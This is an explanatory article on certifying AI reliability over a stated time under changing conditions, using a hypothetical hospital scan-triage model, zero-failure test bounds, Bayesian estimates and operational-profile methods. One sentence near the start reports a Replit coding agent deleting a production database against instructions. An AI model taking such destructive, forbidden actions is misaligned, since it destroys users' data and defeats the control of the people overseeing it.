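# Can AI reliability be certified for a fixed time under stated conditions when those conditions may change?

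## What it means to be reliable for a stated time under stated conditions

Reliability engineering estimates how likely a product is to keep working over a period of use. Its claims give the minimum probability that an item, used in a specified way, will work for a specified time. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants depend on such claims. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

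Hospitals, banks and carmakers now give AI systems work for which a claim of reliability for a stated time under stated conditions would be useful. A good test score does not establish such a claim. Rabanser and colleagues list several AI agents (systems that act through software tools) that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. One of them, a coding assistant made by Replit, deleted a production database against instructions.

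The conditions are the harder problem, because a model's error rate depends on its inputs, and its inputs, users and surroundings can all change before the period ends. The question is whether anyone can certify on day 0 that such a system will perform as required until day 30.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to sort 200 scans a day into urgent and routine, so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The hospital wants the model certified for 30 days, or 6,000 scans.

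### The definition and its four parts

Reliability is usually defined as an item's capacity to "perform as required, without failure", for a stated time and under stated conditions. This definition appears in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), a technical specification (TS 5723) from the two main international standards bodies. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, quotes it. ISO/IEC took the wording, which was not written for AI, from Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the general engineering vocabulary that the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes online.

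Performing "as required" assumes a written requirement. The hospital model has to mark as urgent every scan that shows a finding on the hospital's urgent list. The requirement should also include the model's alarm threshold, because a model that marked all 200 scans urgent would never miss one but would be useless. For systems that reason in steps, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and counts handing a case that the system cannot support to a human as a success. The number of cases handed over needs a limit too, because a system that handed over every case would have a perfect record.

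"Without failure" is harder to apply to AI. Electropedia defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required", which describes a burned-out motor better than a classifier's mistake. A classifier can miss an urgent finding in one scan and sort the next correctly, with no loss of ability and no repair in between. Some errors are also normal for the technology. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), describes AI based on statistical methods as producing outputs "with a given probability of error". If every error is a failure and the probability of error stays above zero, the system will eventually fail. So whoever writes the claim has to define in advance what counts as a failure.

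The interval needs a unit, and ISO/IEC's notes to the definition allow calendar time, operating cycles or distance run. The choice matters because the rate of use can change. Thirty days and 6,000 scans are the same interval only while the hospital takes 200 scans a day; at 300 a day, it reaches 6,000 by day 20. NIST adds that the period can include "the entire lifetime of the system", which is hard to reconcile with a given interval, since nobody knows at the outset how long that lifetime will be or what will happen during it.

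In the same notes, conditions include mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. Pan and colleagues adapt this list for AI as an "operational envelope" that covers intended users, the distribution of inputs, assumptions about connected tools, expected drift and adversarial conditions. ISO/IEC uses a separate term, robustness, for the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A reliability claim assumes fixed conditions, so certifying reliability while conditions change also means certifying some robustness.

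The AI field also has a competing definition that specifies neither a time interval nor conditions. ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as quoted in ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a standard on the subject. TS 5723 contains the identical phrase but lists it under cybersecurity. Because the definition sets no time period, knowing that a system meets it is not enough to calculate the chance that the system will work without failure for the next 30 days.

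An agent can be consistent and still fail, as one of Rabanser and colleagues' metrics shows. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that fails a task on every run scores 1 on it, the same as an agent that always succeeds. They designed the metric this way because they want a measure that accuracy does not drive, and because a failure that recurs on the same tasks is easier to guard against than one that occurs at random. Consistency is useful to know about, but it doesn't answer the hospital's question.

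### From failures per scan to failures per month

Engineers quantify reliability with the reliability function R(t), the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, from time 0 to time t under the stated conditions. Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015) notes that the item is usually assumed to be in working order at time 0.

A related quantity, the failure rate or hazard rate, is the expected number of failures per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. Electropedia defines it exactly as the probability that an item that has survived to time t fails within the next interval Δt, divided by Δt, in the limit as Δt shrinks to zero.

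Both quantities can apply to software, even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the reliability of a program taken by itself meaningless, because its faults are there from the start and it is either correct or incorrect. But a program in use receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its surroundings, and some of those inputs trigger faults, so errors occur at random times.

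From this picture Butler and Finelli derive the conversion that any claim about time needs. Call each occasion on which the system must act a demand, and let p be the probability of failure on each demand. If p is constant and the demands are independent, the probability of no failure in n demands is (1 − p)^n. With K demands per unit of time there are Kt of them by time t, so

R(t) = (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ exp(−Ktp),

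where the approximation is good when p is small. The failure rate is then simply Kp.

These formulas show why accuracy is not reliability. Suppose the hospital model is 99% accurate and, for now, that every error counts as a failure. Then p = 0.01 and, with K = 200 scans a day, the failure rate is 2 a day. On average, the first error comes at the 100th scan, half a day in. The chance of a day without an error is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of 30 days without an error is below 10^−26.

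A score of 99% can still be good, but it is an average over a test set. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies two things this average leaves out: whether the test set resembles the inputs the model will receive in use, and how uncertain it is that the model will operate without failure over a future period.

When conditions change, the failure probability may differ from scan to scan. R(t) is then the product of all the terms (1 − p_i), roughly exp(−Σp_i), so a bad week late in the month counts in full even if every earlier week went well. Butler and Finelli explain in a footnote that an assessor would then have to estimate p as a function of time, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant p. They consider it unrealistic to expect success for systems where estimating a constant p is already infeasible.

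### The definition of failure decides the answer

The hospital could reasonably define failure as any missed urgent finding, meaning even one scan that the model marks routine but that contains something on the urgent list. It could also reasonably define failure as missing urgent findings on more than 2% of all scans in a month, or more than 120 of the 6,000. The table shows the chance of success under each definition, where p is the chance that the model misses an urgent finding on a given scan.

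| p, chance of a miss per scan | No miss in 1 day | No miss in 30 days | At most 120 misses in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | practically 0 | below 0.001% |
| 2% | 2% | practically 0 | about 52% |
| 1% | 13% | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.2% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 55% | practically 100% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 94% | practically 100% |

At p = 1%, the same model with the same errors is very unreliable by one definition and almost perfectly reliable by the other. The hospital can therefore learn almost nothing from a reliability figure unless it also knows how failure was defined. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed failure definition first among their challenges for AI.

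A model can also fail the two definitions for different reasons. Under "any missed urgent finding", chance alone is enough, because missing one odd scan in 6,000 counts as failure even if nothing about the hospital has changed. Under "above 2%", chance hardly matters for a model whose true miss rate is 1%, because independent misses would have to double by coincidence. For such a model to fail, p itself would have to rise to around 2%. The looser definition is therefore much easier to meet, but meeting it depends on the conditions staying the same.

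Severity also complicates the choice. Electropedia lets each field grade its failures from insignificant to catastrophic, and a hospital would treat a missed brain bleed as more serious than a missed hairline fracture. A certificate can set a separate bound on the failure rate for each grade, so that a good record on fractures doesn't hide a poor one on bleeds.

### An interval certificate written out

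A claim complete enough to check can be called an interval certificate. It states with confidence c that R(T) is at least r for a specified system, failure definition, interval T and set of conditions. For the hospital, with the stricter definition of failure, it could read as follows.

> With 95% confidence, triage model version 4.2 has at least a 0.90 probability of missing no urgent finding during the 30 days from 1 March, over at most 6,000 scans, at the alarm threshold used in testing. A miss is a scan that the model marks routine but in which the duty radiologist reports a finding on the hospital's urgent list of 1 March. The claim holds for patients aged 18 or over, scanned at this hospital on scanners A and B under the current protocol, while a radiologist reads every scan within 24 hours.

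The certificate contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 0.90 applies to the month, so even if the certificate is true, as many as one such month in ten may contain a miss, and a single miss in March would not prove it false. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence. The hospital's certificate uses it as a statistical test does, to mean that the procedure behind the certificate gives a true bound in at least 95% of its uses. A Bayesian assessor, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would instead mean that she gives the claim itself a probability of 95%.

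Without the clause about the radiologist, nobody could count the failures. A miss can be identified only by comparison with a later, better reading, so if radiologists stop reading the routine pile, the record will show no misses. Butler and Finelli similarly note that in testing, checking whether a program's answer is right often takes much longer than running the program.

The certificate requires (1 − p)^6000 ≥ 0.90, so the failure probability p can be at most about 0.0000176, or one missed finding in some 57,000 scans. Proving that p is this low takes a large number of test scans, even if nothing changes.

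### How conditions change inside a certificate

The stated conditions define which scans the certificate covers. Designers of automated vehicles call the corresponding set the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. This set does not specify how often each kind of case occurs. Software engineers describe that with the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands a system receives in use. The same program can be dependable for one group of users and poor for another because their profiles differ, so p always depends on both the system and the profile.

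This leaves a gap in any certificate that describes its conditions only as a set. The hospital can meet the conditions all month by using only scanners A and B and scanning only adults, while the mix of adults changes and p changes with it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the evidence came from and the one in use. It can be present from the start if the test scans came from another hospital, in which case the conventional assumption that the item is in working order at time 0 is unjustified.

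Statisticians classify shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change, and the correct answer for any given scan stays the same. For example, the hospital opens a clinic for patients over 75, and more of its scans show old, healed damage. In a label shift, only the frequency of the outcomes changes. A bad influenza season might double the share of urgent scans, though urgent scans look the same as before. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. If a new head of radiology reports borderline lung clots that her predecessor let pass, a scan correctly classed as routine in February would be a missed finding in March. The certificate fixes the date of the urgent list, but this doesn't prevent concept shift, because the interpretation of the list can change while its wording stays the same. Real changes often combine these types, as when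 the influenza season also brings in older patients.

All of these are changes in the world around the model, not in the system itself. If somebody installs a new model version, moves the alarm threshold or replaces the software that prepares the images, the system in use is no longer the one named in the certificate. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence from an earlier configuration may then no longer apply, and they want each such change documented and the affected parts retested. Their classification blurs this distinction somewhat, because it lists covariate and concept drift among the failures of technical components, alongside schema breakage and slow responses, even though no component changes when the patients do.

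The distinction matters in practice because someone changes the system on a particular date, so the hospital can write "void on any update" into the certificate and enforce it. Nobody announces a change in the patient mix, so the hospital has to notice it from the data.

Even this simple rule is hard to apply in two kinds of case. In the first, an outside company makes the change. ISO/IEC's August 2024 outline for the same proposed standard describes a product built on a vendor's language model that always calls the latest version. Some of the vendor's past updates stopped the model from producing output in the form the product needed, and the product's makers could not predict when they would come. In the second, the system is designed to change. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the term "continuous learning" for incremental training that takes place while a system is in operation. A triage model that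 learned this way would differ slightly by day 30 from the one that passed its tests. Pan and colleagues propose to treat each update that such a system retains as a new version, subject to requalification, so a model that updated itself every night would need 30 requalifications during a 30-day certificate.

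## How much testing an interval claim needs when conditions do not change

Suppose nothing at the hospital changes for the whole month. The model and its alarm threshold stay the same, the mix of scans matches the mix in the tests, and a miss on one scan does not affect the chance of a miss on the next. The failure probability p is then constant and the demands are independent. Even in this easiest case, a claim of 30 days without a miss can require years of evidence.

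### Testing without a failure

The most direct test is to run the model on n scans drawn at random from the operational profile and count the misses. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−np), which shrinks as p grows. An assessor who sees no misses and wants 95% confidence can find the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance, and declare that the true p is no higher. If the true p is in fact higher, a clean record turns up less than 5% of the time, so she makes this mistake less than 5% of the time. For any confidence level c she solves exp(−np) = 1 − c, which gives the zero-failure bound:

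p ≤ ln(1/(1 − c)) / n.

Showing that the probability of failure per test is at most p takes about ln 20/p (3/p) tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and ln 100/p (4.6/p) at 99%. So 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the probability is at most one in a thousand.

Suppose the hospital wants a 0.95 probability of a month without a miss, up from the 0.90 in its draft certificate. Then (1 − p)^6000 has to be at least 0.95, so p can be at most about 8.5 in a million. By the zero-failure bound, the model has to sort about 350,000 scans without a miss. Certifying one month would therefore take 1,752 days at 200 scans a day, or nearly five years. A probability of 0.90 would require about 171,000 scans, which would still take more than two years.

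The rate of use cancels out, so the test has to be ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(1/r) times as long as the interval, where r is the required reliability over the interval and c is the confidence level. With both at 0.95, the ratio is about 58, so certifying one day takes 58 days of failure-free operation and certifying a year takes 58 years.

A model that only just deserves the certificate, with p at exactly 8.5 in a million, has a 5% chance of getting through 350,000 scans without a miss. For a 90% chance of passing, p has to be about 0.3 in a million, which is 28 times lower than the rate the test can certify.

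Daniels and Tudor, both from British software-safety firms, argue in their critique of statistical testing, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), that the experiment has to start again after any failure. The statistics don't require this as long as nobody alters the model. One miss in 350,000 scans raises the 95% bound on p from 8.5 to about 13.5 in a million, which still supports a reliability of 0.92 for the month. The hospital does have to start again if the developers fix the fault, because the fixed model is a new system with no record of its own.

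### The chance of surviving as long again

A Bayesian assessor can ask for the probability of a clean month directly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive it for a system with a constant but unknown failure rate λ. If the rate is λ, the chance of no failure during a test of length t0 is exp(−λt0). They assume that the assessor starts out with no preference among possible values of λ, which statisticians call a flat prior. After a test without failures, Bayes' theorem turns this into a belief with density t0·exp(−λt0), so high failure rates have become implausible and low ones have not. The chance of surviving a further time t is then the average of exp(−λt) over that belief:

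R(t | no failure in t0) = ∫ exp(−λt) · t0·exp(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t).

When t equals t0, the chance of survival is one half, so a system that has run for a month without failing has an even chance of running for another month if we know nothing else about it. For a 0.95 chance of surviving 30 days, t0 has to be 570 days, or 114,000 scans.

| Required R(30 days) | Largest p allowed, per million scans | Failure-free days for 95% confidence that R is this high | Failure-free days for t0/(t0 + 30) to be this high |
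|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 116 | 130 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 17.6 | 853 | 270 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 1,752 | 570 |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 8,942 | 2,970 |

The two methods' requirements differ by a factor of about three, mostly because they support different claims. With a flat prior, the probability that λ is below some value x after t0 clean days is 1 − exp(−t0x), which gives the zero-failure bound again. A Bayesian who wants to be 95% sure that R(30 days) is at least 0.95 therefore also needs 1,752 days. The 570 days support the weaker claim that the chance of a clean month is 0.95 on average over all the failure rates the assessor still considers possible, some of which would make the model much less reliable. After 570 clean days, she can be only 62% sure that R(30 days) is at least 0.95. The factor is about three because the average failure rate in her belief is 1/t0, while the 95% limit is ln 20/t0, or about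 3/t0.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the single figure because it is the probability of the event users care about, but it depends on the prior. They concede that a flat prior is unrealistic. They chose it partly because a more obvious way to represent ignorance gives no usable prediction when the test produces no failures.

A more realistic prior can shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini let the assessor describe her prior belief with two numbers, a and b, which changes the result to ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0. If a stays at 1, b acts as extra failure-free time before the test, so a hospital whose earlier experience was equivalent to 300 failure-free days would need only 270 more.

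Strong conclusions need strong priors. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a median time to failure of a million hours and has run for a thousand hours without failing. One prior that would justify accepting the system has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. This prior is stronger than its parameters suggest, because an assessor who holds it believes before any testing that the system has a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The thousand hours of testing raise that to 50%, so nearly all of her confidence came from the prior.

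The assessor could try to get such a prior from the developers' track record. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and she knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh system would still have a 1 in 12 chance of not succeeding. They think even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has checked whether the old ones really succeeded. More recent methods show what an assessor can conclude from only the few prior beliefs she can defend.

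### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion

Aviation targets are far stricter than the hospital's. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 during a 10-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. They calculate that a test ending at the first failure would last, on average, 10^10 hours (1.14 million years) with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

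Stopping the test at the first failure isn't enough, either. Suppose the assessor wants to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, and will tolerate a 5% chance of rejecting the good one. If she stops at the first failure, she has a better than even chance of accepting the bad system. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 2%, but the test with 10,000 copies then takes 342 years.

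A target of 10^−9 failures per hour is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini quote a calculation that this rate gives about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

These times assume that a test runs no faster than the system does in use. But the statistical evidence depends on the number of demands tested, so a system that rarely has to act can be given years' worth of demands in a short test. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the same 10^−9 target requires 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They warn that this does not help with flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second and nobody can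 slow them down.

A hospital that takes a scan about every seven minutes would need about five years to collect 350,000 scans for testing. If its archive already has that many suitable scans, the model could sort them all in about four days, at one second per scan.

Checking whether the model was right is the slow part of testing. If a radiologist took five minutes per scan, 350,000 scans would take her about 29,000 hours. The hospital could use the reports already on file, but those contain mistakes too, and the bound assumes that the assessor sees every failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using these statistics. If the reports reveal only half of the model's misses, the bound on p from a record with no failures doubles. If the model and the radiologists tend to overlook the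 same findings, the reports will reveal fewer of the model's misses, and the bound will be higher still.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their paper after 20 years. Computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, so test length was less of a limit than before. Doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is correct had become more important.

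### What debugging adds

Developers usually fix a fault when they find it and then continue testing. The record is therefore a series of failures, each followed by a fix, and the gaps between failures grow longer if testing goes well. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that fits a trend to those gaps to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix and how reliable it will become with more testing. Researchers have fitted such models to data from driverless cars.

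Littlewood and Strigini apply a reliability growth model to the test record of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Total running time had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had increased less than fourfold.

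| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time divided by mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

This evidence comes from one system and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same pattern consistently in their own work. They explain that faults differ in how often they cause failures, and the ones that do so most often tend to show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

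Extrapolating from past bug fixes suggests that developers could not reach an extreme target in any practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli examine a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extend it to the level that the 10^−9 target requires at ten inputs a second. The program would reach that level after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd causes failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs from the same experiment, finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates generously assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

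Growth models also assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs and that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use these models to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Most models treat every fix as perfect, or average out the bad ones, although a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one. This is a particular worry when developers repair an AI model by retraining, which can change the output for any scan, including those the old version sorted correctly. After the last fix, the only direct evidence about the new version is how it has run since, so the assessor must again use the zero-failure bound.

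### The figures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, includes guidance on judging existing software by its operating history (Annex D of Part 7). According to Ladkin and Littlewood, this guidance rests on the theory behind the zero-failure bound. To show that software fails at most once in 10^x hours or demands, a user needs 3 × 10^x failure-free hours or demands for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99%. The annex is informative, which means that complying with the standard does not require following it.

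Showing with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 hours takes about 460,000 failure-free hours of testing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on safety-critical software, rounds this to "nearly 500,000" and describes the result as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. That description overstates the result, which is 99% confidence that the mean time to failure is at least 100,000 hours. A system with a constant failure rate and a mean of exactly 100,000 hours has only a 37% chance (exp(−1)) of lasting that long. Showing a 95% chance of lasting 100,000 hours, with the same 99% confidence, would take about 9 million failure-free hours.

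The table in the annex is easy to misread too. As Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the lowest safety level for continuously running systems requires 3 million hours of testing for 95% confidence but only 460,000 for 99%. The two figures can't both be right for the same failure limit, because higher confidence takes more testing. The 460,000 hours fits a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, and the 3 million fits a limit of one in a million hours.

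Daniels and Tudor also raise a more basic objection, that software has no constant failure probability to estimate. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program with a counter that overflows works 65,535 times in a row and then fails with certainty. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

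Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions of the method. Each trial has to begin from the same state, which is why engineers reset a reactor's shutdown device after each use. A program with a running counter does not meet this condition. A record of ordinary dates also gives no confidence about a leap day, an input the software has never received. Even if the method did apply, 35,040 hours without failure would show, at 95% confidence, a mean time to failure of at least 11,700 hours, or 16 months, and a failure after four years would not contradict that.

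Ladkin's argument is stronger, but the conditions are hard to meet, and Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of how assessors can overlook one. A developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Any amount of failure-free testing with a good GPS signal would have missed the dependence.

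The hospital model meets some of the conditions more easily than most software does. If its weights are fixed and it stores nothing between scans, the model starts every scan in the same state. Independence is more doubtful, because one patient may have several scans, and a badly adjusted scanner can spoil a whole morning's images. Salako and Zhao (2022) note that assessors often assume independent, identical trials because this simplifies the mathematics. If scans are correlated, 350,000 tests can provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

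### Which targets are within reach

Most systems don't need a failure probability anywhere near the one in a billion of the aviation examples. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) makes this point against abandoning statistical testing altogether. Its example is the software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target. By the zero-failure bound, that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%.

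The target could be so modest because the software was backed up by other protections, including a separate hard-wired system. The whole protection system had to meet a limit of 10^−7, as Littlewood and Strigini mentioned in their earlier retrospective, but nobody had to demonstrate that figure for the software.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to calculate the failure probability of this kind of design. A complex main channel does the work, and a backup, simple enough that it may contain no faults, brings the system to a safe state if the main channel fails. Suppose the main channel fails on one demand in a thousand, the backup has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, and a common cause disables both with probability 10^−5. The system then fails with a probability of about 1.1 × 10^−5. Almost all of that comes from the common cause,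 so further testing of the main channel would hardly improve the figure. The hospital can't copy this design directly, since no simple program can read a scan well enough to serve as the backup. The radiologist who reads every scan within 24 hours limits the harm from a miss, but she can't plausibly be considered perfect.

At 200 scans a day, the hospital's strict target of 8.5 misses per million scans is about 7 misses per 100,000 hours, which is within the range that Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability (10^−3 to 10^−7 failures per hour). So even a moderate target can be infeasible to demonstrate if tests are slow or correct answers are expensive. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others have wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5. They think the reliability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much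 testing someone will pay for.

The amount of testing the hospital needs depends more on the definition of failure than on the budget. The looser definition allows 120 misses a month, so the chance of a good month stays above 0.95 as long as p is below about 1.7%. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 2,000 scans, ten days' worth, and finds 20 misses. The 95% upper bound on p is then about 1.45%, and at that rate the chance of a good month is more than 99.9%. Ten days of scans are therefore enough for this certificate, while the strict one requires nearly five years. But the test only estimates p for those 2,000 scans. If p were 2% on all 6,000 scans of the certified month, the hospital would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of staying within its limit.

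## How a change in inputs changes the failure rate

The failure probability p is an average over the scans the model receives, so it can rise when the mix of scans changes, even if the model stays the same.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write this average as an integral, which they call the probability of misclassification per input:

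p = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

Here x is a possible input, I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of x being the next input. The inputs with I(x) = 1 make up the model's failure region. Under the hospital's strict definition of failure, this region contains every scan that shows an urgent finding but that the model would mark routine, and p is the probability that the next scan falls inside it.

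I(x) depends on the model and the correct answers, while Op(x) depends on patients, doctors and equipment. A covariate shift, such as opening the clinic for patients over 75, changes only Op(x). A concept shift, such as the new head of radiology's stricter reading of lung clots, changes I(x) from 0 to 1 for some scans. A test score combines the two factors into one number, so nobody can recalculate it for a new profile without knowing which inputs the model failed on.

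### Estimating the failure probability cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues propose an assessment method that keeps the two factors separate. They demonstrate it on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a neural network classifies points in a square with sides of length 1. The points could stand for traffic lights, where the dangerous error would be to label a red light green.

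Zhao and colleagues begin by dividing the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that, in real image datasets, inputs with different correct labels lie at least a distance 2r apart. They estimate r from the data as 0.004013 and choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

Next they estimate Op_i, the probability that an input falls in cell i. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each observed point and adds the bumps together. This step needs no labels, so a hospital could use every scan in its archive, including those no radiologist has labeled for this purpose.

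Zhao and colleagues then estimate p_i, the failure probability within each cell, by running the model on random points from the cell and counting the outputs that differ from the cell's correct label. This is a robustness test, which checks whether small changes to an input change the output, except that it compares the outputs with the correct label. Without that comparison, a model that labelled every picture "dog" would pass. They take the correct label from the labelled data in the cell. If those labels conflict, they set p_i to 1. If the cell is empty, they use the label the model gives to most of the random points.

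The last step is to add up the cells:

p = Σ Op_i · p_i.

Each Op_i and p_i is an estimate with a variance. Zhao and colleagues treat these estimates as independent to calculate a variance V for the sum, which gives p + 1.96√V as an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

They tried the method on three sets of points and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

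| Data | Error on the test set | Average of p_i with all cells weighted equally | Estimate of p, weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns use the same model and the same cells, and differ only in the weights. In the Siemens challenge, errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common, so the failure probability under the real profile is 1.6 times that under a flat one. On MNIST, the failure probability is about two-thirds lower under the real profile than under a flat one.

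The difference from the test error is harder to explain. If the test points come from the same profile, the test error estimates p directly, yet on the sparse artificial points it is nearly ten times the cell-based estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models being much more robust on such simple data than on images. Empty cells may also contribute, because if the model is wrong throughout one, the assessor takes its wrong answers as correct labels and counts no failures there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the model does very badly would need a different method, such as paying people to label them.

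Their confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens challenge they report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899, but their formula gives about 0.0088 for that mean and variance. The reported bound would be right if the figures labelled variances were standard deviations.

### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Any dataset would leave almost all of them empty.

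For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress each picture into 8 numbers (MNIST) or 16 (CIFAR-10), divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the cells with the most weight. Testing 170,000 cells for MNIST at 0.43 seconds each took about 20 hours of computing, and testing 23,000 for CIFAR-10 at 6.74 seconds each took about 43 hours. They give no confidence bound for either collection.

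They suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the profile and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This assumption is safe, but it adds 0.01 to p. To meet its strict target of 8.5 in a million, the hospital would have to cover all but a few millionths of its profile. Even the lowest estimate in the table is more than 500 times that target, although the models in these experiments were not built to meet it.

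An extended version of the method replaces the heaviest cells with a random sample. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) draw small regions around images in the dataset, test the model in each and average the results, weighted by the profile. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and on a physical ground robot that reads traffic signs. The estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions. However, the confidence bound covers only sampling error, because they assume that errors in the estimated profile and in the robustness tests are negligible.

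All of these regions surround images already collected, and both versions assume that those images represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say this may not hold, because developers often collect equal numbers of each class so that a model learns them all, and they may not know the future profile or may expect it to change. An assessor could build a more realistic dataset from historical records, simulations and expert judgement, or re-estimate the profile while the system runs. Re-estimation comes too late for a certificate issued on day 0, which must be based on a forecast of the profile.

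### What one new scanner does to the month

If a change in inputs changes the cell weights to Op′_i but leaves the failure probability p_i in each cell the same, the new overall failure probability is p′ = Σ Op′_i · p_i.

Suppose the hospital model starts the month with p at 8.5 in a million, so that R(30 days) is 0.95. Then one scan in 1,000 starts coming from a new scanner, and the model misses an urgent finding on 1% of these scans. This adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, to p, bringing it to about 18.5 in a million. R(30 days) falls from 0.95 to about 0.895, just below the 0.90 in the hospital's draft certificate.

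About six of the month's 6,000 scans come from the new scanner, and the model has a 1% chance of a miss on each. These scans still matter because the target for p is so low that a very rare group can contribute more to p than all the other scans combined. The hospital would probably not notice, since the chance of at least one miss on the new scanner's images during the month is about 6%. Under the looser definition of failure, which allows 120 misses a month, the new scanner would make almost no difference.

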